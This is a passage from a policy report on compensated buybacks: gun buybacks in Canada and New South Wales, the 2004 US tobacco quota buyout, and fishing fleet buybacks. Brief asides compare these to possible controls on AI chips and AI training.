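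The share of guns that individuals have given up is lower. The government has said it will publish final collection figures when the programme is complete. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* comes from a partisan outlet but cites the department's spending records, which list C$58.4 million for payments to individuals at the end of September. At the budgeted average price, that would pay for about 32,000 guns, a little under half of those declared. This is a rough estimate, and the true number would be higher if the guns were cheaper on average or some owners were still waiting for payment. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), also citing federal records, puts surrenders at 41 percent of the banned guns. The accuracy of that percentage also depends on the estimate of how many banned guns there are.

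Both sides are unhappy with the result. The coalition calls the buyback "wasteful, ineffective and divisive". In late October its president predicted that the government would end the programme with few guns collected and make the remaining owners surrender theirs without compensation (Dhaliwal, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*, 2026). The government replies that owners had one opportunity to be paid and that it expects to win in court. PolySeSouvient, a gun-control group, blamed weak political leadership for the low turnout. It also objected that ministers had extended the amnesty before anyone asked a court to order it (paNOW, *Feds extend amnesty for owners of banned firearms*, 2026).

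### New South Wales: flat prices and a register

In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. New South Wales responded within days with a law that limits recreational hunters to four guns each, and farmers and target shooters to ten. Collectors and dealers have no limit. The law also moves pump-action rifles and some other types into a stricter licence category, and restricts most licences to Australian citizens. The state estimates that these changes affect up to 274,000 registered guns, about 24 percent of its total, and about 50,000 licence holders, an average of between five and six guns each, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*.

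The NSW buyback opened on 2 November 2026 and is due to run for a year. The state and federal governments are splitting the compensation equally. Prices depend only on the type of gun. The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW* lists A$450 for an air rifle, A$600 for a rimfire rifle (a small-calibre rifle used to shoot rabbits), A$1,000 for a more powerful centrefire rifle, A$650 or A$850 for a shotgun, and A$850 or A$1,000 for a handgun. If owners surrendered all 274,000 guns at these prices, compensation would total between A$123 million and A$274 million.

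Seven prices are much easier to administer than New Zealand's 350. They also suit a limit on numbers better than a ban on particular models, because an owner who has too many guns can choose which to give up. Someone with 14 rifles and a limit of ten will presumably hand in the four least valuable. If one is a worn .22 that would sell for A$200, the government will pay A$600 for it. Owners whose guns have moved into a stricter category have less choice, and a flat price can be far below what their guns are worth.

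The state plans to offer valuations for expensive guns from early 2027. The owner will pay a fee, the gun must be worth at least A$3,000, and compensation will be capped at A$10,000. Because of the threshold, the owner of a centrefire rifle worth A$2,900 receives A$1,000, while the owner of one worth A$3,100 might receive close to its full value. Officials have advised owners who want a valuation not to surrender their guns yet.

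#### What the register changes

Unlike in 1996, police in New South Wales now have a record of each licence holder's guns, so they can count the guns above the limit and identify the owners. An owner applies through an online account that lists their guns, receives a case number and books an appointment. The register can also show when owners comply without surrendering guns. For example, if a hunter sells two surplus rifles to someone still below the limit, the number of guns surrendered doesn't change, but the register shows that the hunter is now within the law.

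This count excludes unregistered guns. Their owners can surrender them under a permanent amnesty, but the scheme doesn't pay for them, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *National Gun Buyback Scheme*. This avoids the 1996 problem of paying for weapons that were already illegal. However, a rate based on the register will measure compliance only among people who had already told police about their guns, and they are probably the most likely to comply. A register of AI chips would have the same limitation.

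#### The first month

Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in November, or 0.7 percent of the 274,000, and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, these make up 4 percent. At November's pace, the state would collect about 23,000 guns in a year, or 9 percent.

November is a poor guide to compliance, though. *Buyback bookings* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that only six police stations accepted guns at the start. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reports that owners in Armidale, Tamworth and some other country towns have to wait until January to hand anything in locally, and that the rules on who may keep more than ten guns weren't final when the buyback opened. The ownership limits are not yet in force, and the state hasn't announced a date. Owners above the limit can legally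 keep their guns for now, so the scheme works as a voluntary buyback. The 274,000 figure is also a maximum, which exemptions and private sales will reduce.

#### Objections from owners and dealers

Graham Park, president of the Shooters Union Australia, said the prices were so low that they amounted to theft, and he predicted a black market, according to New England Times' *NSW gun buyback announced amid state and federal repeal push*. The Sporting Shooters' Association argues in *National Firearms Buyback* that even a fair price for a gun leaves out the permit fee, the large safe the owner had to buy, the transport case, the cleaning tools for that calibre and the leftover ammunition. These are real losses, and most of them are easy to value. The government has partly covered the ammunition, with a single payment of A$150 to an owner who surrenders at least a kilogram of it along with a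 gun.

Dealers can apply for grants of up to A$25,000 and receive A$500 off their licence fees over two years. Jamie Chaffey, a federal member of parliament who wants to repeal the reforms, says small gun businesses are carrying losses and face closure. The government has promised more industry support in 2027 but has given no details. The 1996 scheme offered dealers a formula for lost profits, but the government has not so far offered one this time.

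Critics also question the buyback's purpose. *None of them* (Perez, 2026) reports that the state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, told a radio interviewer she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. The government defends the buyback partly as a way to reduce gun theft. Thieves take more than one legally owned gun a day in New South Wales, and these thefts are the main source of guns for the illegal market. But the state has 1.1 million registered guns, so if the 274,000 are as likely to be stolen as the others, removing all of them would prevent roughly 90 thefts a year. The government's separate argument, that the buyback could help prevent another mass shooting, can't be tested with one month of surrenders.

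### What raised or lowered compliance

Canada provides the best evidence that a payment deadline works. Wilson's article of 27 March 2026 gives the government's count as 51,000 declared guns, and the count was more than 67,000 when the declaration period closed four days later. About a quarter of the guns were therefore declared in the final days, even if the earlier figure was slightly out of date.

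The effect of the repeated amnesties is less certain. They removed the legal risk of waiting, and the gun lobby publicised this. In *REMINDER* (Wilson 2026), the coalition told its members they could let the October deadline pass without worry. Owners who hope to win in court, or expect another extension, have good reason to keep their guns. But the latest extension came after the individual declaration period had closed, so it can't explain why so few owners declared. Owners may plausibly have learned from earlier extensions not to take deadlines seriously, but nobody has measured this.

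The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) gives only weak evidence that provincial opposition reduced participation. The table covers the six provinces whose positions CFJC Today reported, with rates based on approximate 2025 populations.

| Province | Position on the programme | Guns declared | Declared per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
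| Ontario | Refused | 27,487 | 170 |
| Manitoba | Refused | 2,442 | 160 |
| Alberta | Refused | 7,334 | 150 |
| Quebec | Supported | 9,801 | 110 |
| Saskatchewan | Refused | 1,255 | 100 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Refused | 484 | 90 |

Quebec was the only province to support the buyback, yet its residents declared fewer guns per head than people in three provinces that refused. They may have owned fewer of the banned types. Saskatchewan's rate, which is well below neighbouring Manitoba's, is a stronger hint that provincial opposition reduced declarations, because CJME reported that Saskatchewan's government went beyond refusing and offered owners a way to keep their guns. But compliance rates can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many banned guns each province had.

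The effect of a register is also hard to isolate. The Australian Capital Territory recovered 96 percent of its registered banned guns in 1996–97, but that figure doesn't show how the same owners would have behaved if police had had no list. Canada could run a better test because, before the 2020 ban, owners had to register AR-15s but not most versions of the Ruger Mini-14, another of the banned rifles. The government could compare the share of registered AR-15s that owners declared with a good estimate for the Mini-14 to see whether people were more likely to come forward when police already knew about their guns.

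New Zealand gave owners a firm deadline and paid close to full price for guns in good condition. Either could have encouraged people to comply, but every owner faced the same deadline and rules, so there is no comparison group. In New South Wales, owners may be holding back because they dislike the prices, want a valuation, hope for an exemption or a repeal, or live too far from a participating police station. Distance should matter less after January, when more stations join. If surrenders stay low in towns that gain one, distance was not the main obstacle.

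## Pricing a legal right by formula: the US tobacco quota buyout of 2004

The US Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004 by changing the law. Quotas existed only in official records, so the government did not have to find them, as police running a gun buyback have to find guns. The harder problems were deciding what a quota was worth and how to divide the money between the people who owned quotas and the people who farmed with them.

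### How a permission became property

From 1938, the federal government kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much leaf farmers could sell. Every year the Department of Agriculture set a national quota and divided it among farms with a history of growing tobacco. A farm's quota was the weight its farmer could sell that year. If nobody at auction bid above a guaranteed minimum price, a farmers' cooperative bought the leaf with a government loan. In 2004 the minimum was $1.69 a pound for flue-cured tobacco and $1.87 for burley, the two main types.

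The minimum price was higher than the cost of growing the leaf, so the right to sell it was valuable. Many quota owners had retired or inherited a family farm, and they rented their quota to working farmers. In the mid-1990s, growers rented 56 percent of the burley quota they used and 67 percent of the flue-cured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress*. By 2003, the average rent was $0.57 a pound for burley and $0.63 for flue-cured, roughly a third of the price of the leaf. Owners could also sell quota to active growers, and quota raised the value of a farm.

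The US Department of Agriculture set the national quota to match expected demand, which was falling because Americans were smoking less and the minimum price made American leaf much more expensive than Brazilian leaf. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) reports that foreign leaf rose from 38 percent of the tobacco in US-made cigarettes in 1995 to nearly 60 percent in 2004. The national quota for the two main types of tobacco fell 54 percent, from 1,678 million pounds in 1997 to 773 million in 2004.

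Growers still had barns and machinery to pay for, so they bid against each other for the remaining quota, which pushed up rents. The Congressional Research Service thinks emergency aid from the government and the cigarette companies made this worse by giving growers more money to bid with. If so, some of the aid meant for growers went to the quota owners they rented from.

The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Tobacco Quota Buyout* describes how earnings fell for a typical burley grower in Tennessee. In 1997 he could sell 10,000 pounds, his quota cost 8 to 10 cents a pound, and he kept $8,000 to $9,000. By 2004 he could sell only 4,200 pounds, the quota cost more than 60 cents a pound, and he kept $1,000 at most.

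### The bargain in Congress

Quota owners wanted compensation, and growers who rented quota wanted to stop paying rent. Many health groups hoped the buyout law would also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the leading US cigarette maker, supported both a buyout and regulation, and was the only major manufacturer known to support either. It stood to gain from cheaper leaf. The Congressional Research Service calculated that a saving of 60 cents a pound would be worth $270 million a year to US manufacturers.

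In 2001 a presidential commission recommended a buyout funded by a cigarette tax of about 17 cents a pack for five years. It also recommended replacing quotas with licences that only active growers could hold and nobody could rent out. By 2004 the House and Senate had each attached a different plan to a corporate tax bill.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to owners, per pound | $7 | $8 | $7 |
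| Maximum payment to growers, per pound | $3 | $4 | $3 |
| Total cost | $9.6 billion | $12 billion | At most $10.14 billion |
| Source of money | US Treasury | Manufacturers and importers | Manufacturers and importers |
| Yearly instalments | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Limits on future growing | None | Permits for active growers | None |
| FDA regulation of tobacco | No | Yes | No |

The final law combined the House's lower prices with the Senate's source of money. It included the buyout that Philip Morris and the health groups had supported, but not the regulation they had wanted with it. Some health advocates had never liked the idea of removing quotas, because quotas limited how much tobacco Americans could grow.

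### The formula and what it paid

The U.S. Congress' *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004* (2004) used two kinds of quota. Basic quota was the weight the department assigned to a farm. Effective quota was the weight the farm could actually market that year, after adjustments for selling more or less than its quota in earlier years. The law set the payments as follows:

- Owner's total = $7 × pounds of basic quota in 2002
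- Grower's total = $3 × pounds of effective quota in 2002 × (years grown out of 2002, 2003 and 2004) ÷ 3

The government would pay both amounts in ten equal yearly instalments from 2005 to 2014. The owner's payment went to whoever owned the farm on 22 October 2004, the day the president signed the law.

Suppose a family owned 10,000 pounds of quota, with basic and effective quota equal, and grew tobacco on it in all three years. It would receive $70,000 as owner and $30,000 as grower, paid at $10,000 a year for ten years. If it had skipped one year, the grower's payment would fall to $20,000. If it had owned only 4,000 pounds and rented the rest, it would receive $58,000 and its landlords $42,000.

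Because payments to owners were based on 2002 quotas, officials could take the weights from existing records. Using 2002 was also generous to owners, because quotas for the two main types of tobacco were 17 percent larger that year than in 2004, so owners were paid for pounds they had already lost. Growers could more easily influence whether they qualified, because the qualifying years ran up to the buyout. Dohlman and colleagues write that many older growers expected the buyout and kept farming to qualify.

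#### What the instalments were worth

Ten annual payments of $10,000 are worth less than $100,000 today, because money received today can earn interest. Their present value is the single sum that would be worth the same now. At 5 percent interest, with the first payment a year away, the family's payments had a present value of about $77,000, and the owner's $7 a pound was worth $5.41.

The law let people sell their remaining payments to a bank for a lump sum, which the government itself didn't offer. Most sellers did this in late 2005, after the first instalment. The agricultural economist Blake Brown reports that banks commonly paid 83 percent of the remaining total (Brown 2013, in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*). The family in the example would have given up nine payments totalling $90,000 for $74,700 in cash.

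The real cost of selling was much less than the $15,300 difference, because the family received its money years earlier. Ten-year government bonds then paid about 4 percent. At that rate, with the next instalment three months away, the nine payments were worth about $76,600, so the family lost about $1,900 by selling them. Some banks paid less. *Lump Sum versus Annuity*, by Pushkarskaya and Marshall, gives an average of about 80 percent of face value for 2005 and 2006, which would put the cost at $4,600. Officials limited what banks could charge by publishing a maximum discount rate each month, according to the Social Security Administration's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program (TTPP) or The Tobacco Buyout* (2023).

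Pushkarskaya and Marshall surveyed Kentucky farmers while they were making this choice. Of the 378 who gave usable answers, 24 percent took a lump sum. The odds of doing so were 3.7 times higher among farmers who planned to pay off debts and 5.4 times higher among those starting a business, who may have needed the cash early. Farmers who lived further from the banks in Lexington or Louisville were less likely to sell their payments. Only 14 percent of the households contacted had replied, and the sample had too many large growers, so the 24 percent may not hold for Kentucky as a whole. Nationally, recipients had sold about a third of the payments by 2012.

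Banks offered good prices for the payments because they considered them as safe as government bonds. But in 2013 the White House budget office decided that automatic spending cuts applied to the final instalment, which could shrink by up to 7.2 percent, or about $68 million. This surprised those involved, because the money came from the tobacco industry. NCSU's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (2013) puts the banks' share of the loss at about $22 million. Brown wrote at the time that congressional offices were confident of reversing the cut.

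### Compulsory abolition, optional payment

The law ended the quotas from the 2005 crop onwards, whether or not their owners agreed. It required the department to offer every owner and grower a contract for payment, but an owner who never applied still lost the quota and got nothing. The law described the payments as "full and fair consideration" for the loss, but left no room to negotiate the price. Applicants could appeal decisions about their eligibility or the amount due under the formula, first to a county committee and then to a national one.

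The department wrote to some 600,000 people and advertised in farm publications and on regional radio, according to Reaves (2005) in *Conference Held on Impacts of Tobacco Buyout*. Applications were open from 14 March to 17 June 2005. Almost everyone with a substantial claim seems to have applied. In *Tobacco Quota Buyout*, Womach (2005) estimated from the department's quota records that owners were due $6.71 billion and growers $2.91 billion. Brown's figures for the first instalment imply ten-year totals of $6.67 billion and $2.87 billion. If both sets of figures are right, people claimed about 99 percent of the money available.

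That figure isn't comparable with a gun buyback's compliance rate. Quota owners had nothing to hide or hand over, the government already knew who they were, and they gained nothing by refusing the money. They could also keep growing tobacco, because the law now let anyone grow any amount anywhere in the country. The buyout therefore paid people for a lost privilege and did not remove a dangerous product. It is useful evidence on how to price a right and fund the payments, but provides little on how to enforce a ban.

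The number of recipients is uncertain. Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, expected payments to go to about 437,000 owners and 57,000 growers, while Womach, using a 1999 count, put the owners at about 416,000. The first instalment consisted of about 384,000 payments to owners and 183,000 to growers. There were three times as many grower payments as tobacco farms. The law counted landlords, tenants and sharecroppers as growers if they shared the risk of the crop, so several people could split the payment for one farm. A person who grew tobacco in two counties could also have two contracts.

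### The levy on manufacturers

Owners and growers were due about $9.6 billion in total. Another $0.5 billion was available to cover losses on unsold tobacco that cooperatives had bought at the minimum price. Both amounts came from a levy on companies that made or imported tobacco products for the US market.

Every quarter, officials worked out how much money the programme needed and divided the amount between types of product. In the first year, cigarettes accounted for 96.3 percent, cigars for 2.8 percent, and snuff, pipe tobacco and other products for the rest. Within each type, companies paid in proportion to the volume they sold. A company with 30 percent of cigarette sales would have paid about 29 percent of the total, or $290 million in a year when the programme cost $1 billion. Officials updated the shares as sales changed, so a company that lost customers paid less and its rivals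 paid more. A company could dispute its share, but it had to pay the undisputed part immediately.

Because the levy had to raise a fixed sum, the charge per pack would rise if people smoked less. At 2004 sales, the charge was about 5 cents. Brown thinks manufacturers probably passed most of the levy on to smokers. A government could put a similar levy on lawful AI services.

The manufacturers also saved money. In 1999, after settling lawsuits with the states, they had agreed to pay tobacco farmers and quota owners $5.15 billion over 12 years. That agreement ended automatically if manufacturers funded a buyout, and Womach estimates that they still owed $2.6 billion under it. Tobacco leaf was also about to become cheaper. At a 2005 conference that Reaves describes, the economist Kelly Tiller estimated that after these savings the buyout would cost manufacturers only 1.3 to 2.7 cents a pack.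 She had studied share prices around key dates in the buyout's progress and found that investors generally saw it as good news for the companies.

Growers in Pennsylvania and Maryland lost their payments under the 1999 agreement and received nothing from the buyout because they had stayed outside the quota system. Womach puts the lost payments at about $11 million in Pennsylvania and $16 million in Maryland.

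### Whether the price was fair

Congress paid owners far more than quota had been selling for. In Kentucky, quota sold for an average of $1.75 a pound in 1999, $2.08 in 2000 and $2.58 in 2001. Even at its present value of $5.41 a pound, the owner's payment was about twice the 2001 price.

The $7 figure started as $8, which most of the buyout bills offered. The Congressional Research Service notes that $8 is the present value, at 5 percent interest, of collecting the average 1999 Kentucky rent of $0.40 a year forever ($0.40 ÷ 0.05). But in 2001 buyers paid $2.58 for quota that earned $0.62 a year, which at the same interest rate makes sense only if they expected about five more years of rent.

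Whether owners were overpaid depends largely on how long the quotas would have lasted. An owner with 10,000 pounds of burley quota earned about $5,700 in rent in 2003, and her buyout payments were worth about $54,000. At 5 percent interest, she would have needed about 13 more years of rent at that level to match the buyout by keeping her quota. Dohlman and colleagues compare the payments with longer-run average rents and find that $7 a pound equalled 16 years of rent for flue-cured tobacco and 21 for burley. They did not discount the instalments, but they note that rents might have fallen if the government had cut quotas or prices further.

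Owners argued that the market price was unfairly low because the government had helped reduce it by discouraging smoking. Quotas had also shrunk, so someone who owned 10,000 pounds in 1997 had about 5,400 by 2002 and would receive about $37,800, or $3.78 per original pound. Congress had already bought out peanut quotas in 2002, and the Congressional Research Service's *Comparing Quota Buyout Payments for Peanuts and Tobacco* (2003) found the proposed tobacco rates "substantially comparable" when measured against past rents. *The End of the Federal Tobacco Program* (Brown, Rucker and Thurman, 2007) sets out several standards for judging whether the payments were appropriate but does not choose one, according to Dohlman and colleagues.

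$7 was a high price for quota as it stood in 2004. Buyers spending their own money had valued it at much less, even though some of them may already have been expecting a buyout. Owners have a stronger case for compensation for the earlier cuts to their quota, but the formula didn't measure those cuts. It paid the same $7 to a family whose quota had halved since 1997 and to someone who had bought quota cheaply in 2001.

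#### Paying the growers as well

The separate payment to growers is harder to justify as compensation, at least for those who rented quota. Flue-cured prices fell by 37 cents a pound in the first year after the buyout, but these growers no longer paid rent of about 66 cents a pound, so they were about 29 cents a pound better off before receiving any of the $3. For burley, the price fell by 43 cents and renters saved about 52 cents. Growers who owned their quota faced the same price drops and saved no rent, but they also received the owner's $7.

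There were still reasons to pay the growers. They lost a guaranteed price, and some had equipment that would be worth little if they couldn't compete. They were also the people whose support tobacco-state politicians most needed. Under a ban on training, companies that rent AI chips would be worse off than the growers were, because they would no longer pay rent but would also have to stop training.

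### After the quotas

Dohlman and colleagues estimate that 54 percent of flue-cured and burley growers stopped growing tobacco within a year. The figure is rough because it combines the department's separate farm surveys for 2004 and 2005. About 41 percent of burley growers left farming altogether, compared with 27 percent of flue-cured growers, who had larger farms and more alternative crops.

The national farm census shows a larger drop, from about 57,000 tobacco farms in 2002 to 16,234 in 2007. Brown warns that part of this drop comes from a change in counting, because the earlier census included landlords who shared the cost of a crop. The number of farms had also fallen by 68 percent in the twenty years before 2002, so many growers would have left anyway. Since some had stayed on only to qualify for the payment, the buyout probably concentrated several years of departures into one.

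The remaining farms grew larger. The average flue-cured farm had 32 acres of tobacco in 2004 and 84 in 2007, and the average burley farm went from 5 acres to more than 10. A University of Illinois study of Kentucky, described in ScienceBlog's *Tobacco farmers a model for deregulation?*, found that productivity rose by 44 percent over ten years as the number of farms fell from about 40,000 to 8,500. Productivity had dropped at first, according to the study, because farmers held back on improvements once they expected a buyout.

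Tobacco prices fell by more than 20 percent in the first year after the buyout. Output of flue-cured and burley, the two main types, dropped from 814 million pounds in 2004 to 584 million in 2005, the lowest in decades, then recovered to 701 million by 2008. Cheaper leaf and a weaker dollar helped exports. Burley output stayed low, but farmers harvested nearly as many acres of flue-cured tobacco in 2008 as before the buyout. Brown had expected stronger demand and blames higher cigarette taxes and smoking bans for the shortfall.

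Most recipients of owner's payments weren't farming tobacco. Womach counts about 358,000 landlords among the owners. The buyout replaced their rent with a fixed income for ten years, and many were retired farmers who had lived partly on that rent. The average owner's payment was about $17,400 over the ten years, but state averages ranged from about $4,700 in West Virginia to $167,000 in Florida. Growers used the money to retire, pay off debts or expand. Brown reports that some of those who expanded their tobacco crop found they couldn't compete without the guaranteed price, and most of them had given up tobacco by 2013.

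## Buying from willing sellers: fishing vessel and licence buybacks

Congress paid tobacco quota owners $7 a pound and ended the quotas whether or not the owners wanted to sell. Fisheries authorities usually let fishers choose whether to sell. They invite owners to name a price for leaving, buy out those who offer the best value, and let the rest keep fishing. This can shrink a fleet within months. Keeping it small is harder, because the remaining owners, and sometimes the sellers, have good reasons to replace the boats that left.

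### Why governments buy out fishing boats

Fishing capacity is the amount of fish a fleet can catch, and many fleets have far more than they need. If a government limits the total catch but doesn't divide it between boats, each owner earns more by catching fish before the others do. In this "race to fish", an owner who fits a bigger engine takes part of the others' catch, so they fit bigger engines too. The owners then spend more on machinery to catch the same total amount of fish.

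A buyback is easier for the industry to accept than cancelling licences or tightening the limits until some owners go bankrupt, because people who leave receive money and people who stay have more fish to catch. Squires, Joseph and Groves (2006), in *Buybacks in Fisheries*, argue that people in a smaller, more profitable fleet are also more willing to cooperate on better rules.

The government then has to choose whether to buy the licence, the boat or both. Buying only the licence is usually cheapest, but the owner keeps the boat and can use it in another fishery. If the government buys only the boat, the licence may be transferred to a more powerful one. Buying both prevents these outcomes but costs the most.

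Governments can also have trouble reselling the boats they buy. British Columbia tried to resell salmon boats to help pay for a buyback, but many didn't sell quickly. According to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a survey of programmes around the world, the government had to maintain the unsold boats while some lost value and others sank.

### The Pacific groundfish auction of 2003

Groundfish, such as sole, sablefish and rockfish, mostly live near the seabed. By 2000, groundfish stocks on the US Pacific coast were so depleted that the federal government declared the fishery a disaster, and fishery managers estimated that 70 percent of the boats were redundant. In February 2003 Congress authorised a buyback of up to $46 million for trawlers, which catch fish by towing a net.

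The National Marine Fisheries Service ran the Pacific Coast groundfish buyback as a reverse auction, in which owners name their selling price and the government accepts the best offers. The agency set out the rules in *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2003). Owners had most of August to submit a sealed bid, which they couldn't change or withdraw. Binding bids discourage owners from naming a price just to see what happens. In an earlier New England buyback, owners could still back out after their bids had won.

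The agency scored each bid by dividing the price by the value of the boat's average yearly catch in its best three years between 1998 and 2001. It accepted the lowest score first and worked upwards until the next bid would have taken the total over budget. Owners couldn't improve their scores by catching more fish, because the scores used catches from years that were already over.

#### How the score changes which boats leave

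Suppose a government has $600,000 to spend and three owners bid.

| Boat | Bid | Average yearly catch | Bid per dollar of catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | $100,000 | $2.00 |
| B | $400,000 | $500,000 | $0.80 |
| C | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.60 |

If officials rank the bids by price per vessel, they buy A and B, which together caught $600,000 of fish a year. If they rank the bids by price per dollar of catch, they spend the whole budget on C, which caught $1 million a year. A government that reports its success by the number of boats removed would prefer the first result, even though the second removes two-thirds more fishing for the same money.

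Scoring by past catch also shuts out owners who hold a permit but don't use it, because they can't get a competitive score at any realistic price. One person asked the agency to set a basic price for such permits, but it replied that Congress's formula required past catches. The government therefore spent its money on active boats and left the unused permits with their owners.

#### The result

The auction drew 108 bids totalling $59.8 million. NMFS accepted 92 of them, at an average of about $497,000, according to a second notice with the same title published that November. The 16 it turned down averaged about $877,000, though some may have been for larger boats. The final count in NMFS's *Fishery conservation and management* is 91 vessels and 239 permits for $45.66 million, which is one vessel and $90,000 lower. Of the permits, 121 were for crab and shrimp, which sellers also had to give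 up.

On 4 December, less than five months after the invitation to bid, the sellers had to stop fishing with these boats for good. They could keep a boat for another purpose but couldn't fish with it anywhere or move it to a foreign register. Boats registered only with a state had to go for scrap. The boats had earned 40 percent of the trawl fleet's revenue in 2002, as Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) report in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*

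#### The vote and the loan

Taxpayers contributed $10 million. The government lent the other $36 million to the fishers who stayed, to be repaid over 30 years through a fee of up to 5 percent on the value of their catch. Because these fishers would be paying, the agency held a vote on the fee after the auction. It sent a ballot for every permit in the seven fisheries that would share the debt, and weighted each fishery's votes by its share. Voters knew how many boats would leave and what the buyback would cost. If they had rejected the fee, none of the sales would have gone through.

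The agency received 1,105 votes, and after weighting, 86 percent were in favour. This figure probably overstates support among the people who would have to pay, because owners who had bid to leave also received ballots, and the agency didn't tell them whether their bids had succeeded until after the vote.

The groundfish fleet owed $28.4 million on its buyback loan at 6.97 percent interest, and about $4.2 million of interest built up before it made its first payment, according to Holland, Steiner and Warlick, in *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017). From 2006 to 2010 the fees covered the interest but didn't reduce the debt, which was more than $32.5 million in 2011. The crab and shrimp fleets had repaid their smaller loans by 2017. NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program* reports that the government cut the groundfish debt by $5.9 million in 2020 under a federal spending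 law, and that the fee has been 2.25 percent since January 2025. Squires and colleagues had warned that the public carries much of the risk when a government lends an industry money for a buyback.

### How capacity comes back

*Having it all* (2017) reviewed buybacks in Australia, the United States, British Columbia and Norway and concluded that none was "a resounding success". Unused permits, more intensive fishing and new investment had weakened them. The most detailed figures come from GAO's *Entry of Fishermen Limits Benefits of Buyback Programs* (2000), a review by the US Congress's audit office. The table compares the review's three cases with the Pacific groundfish programme.

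| Programme | What the government bought | Cost | Sellers' share of the catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | 79 vessels and their permits | $24.4 million | 19% |
| Washington State salmon, 1995–96 | 436 permits | $9.3 million | 24% of one fleet |
| Washington State salmon, 1998 | 391 permits | $4.7 million | 14% of two fleets |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | 9 vessels and their permits | $90.2 million | 10% |
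| Pacific groundfish, 2003 | 91 vessels and 239 permits | $45.7 million | 40% of trawlers' revenue |

#### The least productive boats leave first

An owner knows better than the government how well a boat catches fish and which repairs it will soon need. If the government offers the same price for every boat of a certain size, owners of poor boats have the most to gain by accepting. Economists call this adverse selection. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that in several programmes the boats sold were older, in worse repair and less productive than the rest. Many of the owners were near the end of their careers, so the government was paying them to leave fishing when they would soon have left anyway.

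British Columbia's salmon buyback of 1998–2000 met its target of removing 1,400 licences, but didn't substantially reduce the fleet's ability to catch salmon. A government official thought many of those who left had been among the less effective fishers. In New England, 13 of the 54 sellers GAO interviewed said they took part because they could sell an old boat or get more than the market price. Scoring bids by catch reduces this problem, because the owner of a poor boat can win only with a low bid.

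#### Unused permits come back into use

New England had 1,763 groundfish permits in 1996, and the holders of 691 of them caught nothing that year. The buyback removed 79 active boats but did not restrict the unused permits. By 1998, 62 boats that had been inactive were catching groundfish.

The 62 boats caught about 1.5 million pounds in 1998, or 10 percent of what the departed boats had caught, so after two years the buyback had kept most of its reduction in catch. That reduction was vulnerable, though, because the 62 boats had more than two-thirds of the departed boats' capacity, judged by length, tonnage and engine power, and could catch much more if stocks recovered. The Department of Commerce, which oversees the fisheries service, defended the programme by saying it was partly disaster relief. GAO replied that relief can lead to another disaster if it leaves too many boats in place.

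Australia's 1998 buyback in its southeast trawl fishery removed a large amount of unused fishing capacity but missed its target for reducing actual fishing. Some sellers of unused licences appear to have spent the money on their active boats. The fishery still became more profitable, and productivity rose by an average of 39 percent, but the government held another buyback in 2005. Cancelling or restricting unused permits by rule would be cheaper than buying them, though their owners would presumably object.

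#### The remaining boats get better

After a buyback, each remaining boat can earn more, which gives its owner both the money and a reason to buy better equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls this "capital stuffing" and warns that it can cancel the benefits of removing boats. (Owners of AI chips could do the same after a buyback by replacing the chips they kept with faster ones.)

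British Columbia held salmon buybacks in 1970, 1981, 1993, 1996 and 1998–2000, and in 2011 received another C$28.5 million to shrink part of the fleet. Upgrades were only one reason for the later rounds, since salmon runs and prices also fell. But owners had the same incentive to upgrade after each round as before it. Italy tried to control upgrades directly by allowing an owner to build a new trawler only after scrapping one at least 20 percent larger. Such a rule limits a boat's size but doesn't stop the owner from fitting better electronics or nets.

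#### Sellers go back to fishing

Of the 54 New England sellers in GAO's survey, 22 still worked mainly in the groundfish fishery and nine mainly caught lobster, which was also overfished in much of the area. Twelve had used buyback money to buy another boat. The auditors traced eight of the boats that sellers had bought to return to groundfish. These boats caught 0.8 million pounds in 1996 under their previous owners and 1.5 million in 1998 under the new ones. That increase offset about another 5 percent of the buyback's reduction.

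Washington State bought only permits, so sellers kept their boats. Catch records showed 180 sellers fishing in Alaska and 49 in Oregon in 1998, together about 30 percent of all sellers. Those in Oregon increased their salmon catch by more than 70 percent between 1994 and 1998. Those in Alaska caught less salmon than before but more than three times as much of other fish. Washington's own fleet shrank, partly because of poor salmon runs, and the number of permits fell by 38 percent in four years. But more than half of the remaining permits had no catch in 1998, so many fishers could return if conditions improved.

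The Pacific groundfish rules barred the boats from fishing but allowed their owners to continue. When people asked the agency to prevent sellers from buying crab permits and gear, or from ever fishing again, it answered that Congress had not given it that power. Residents of two Oregon ports later complained that some sellers had spent their buyback money on crab pots.

#### Owners wait for the next buyback

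Reuter and Mouzos warned that expecting another buyback makes buying a gun less risky, and the same applies to fishing boats. Owners may buy more boats than they otherwise would, or keep an unused permit in the hope of selling it.

There is less evidence about the effects of expecting a buyback than about the other problems. In Norway, boat owners reportedly planned to fund a buyback themselves but dropped the plan when they learned that the government would pay. The state funded a series of buybacks in Norway's herring and mackerel fleet from 1979, but the fleet's profits didn't seem to rise until the mid-1990s, after the programme had ended. In British Columbia, the price of salmon licences at least doubled after the 1998–2000 buyback, although salmon prices and catches had fallen. Hopes of another buyback could explain part of that increase, but so could the smaller number of licences.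 Neither case shows how many boats people bought because they expected a buyback.

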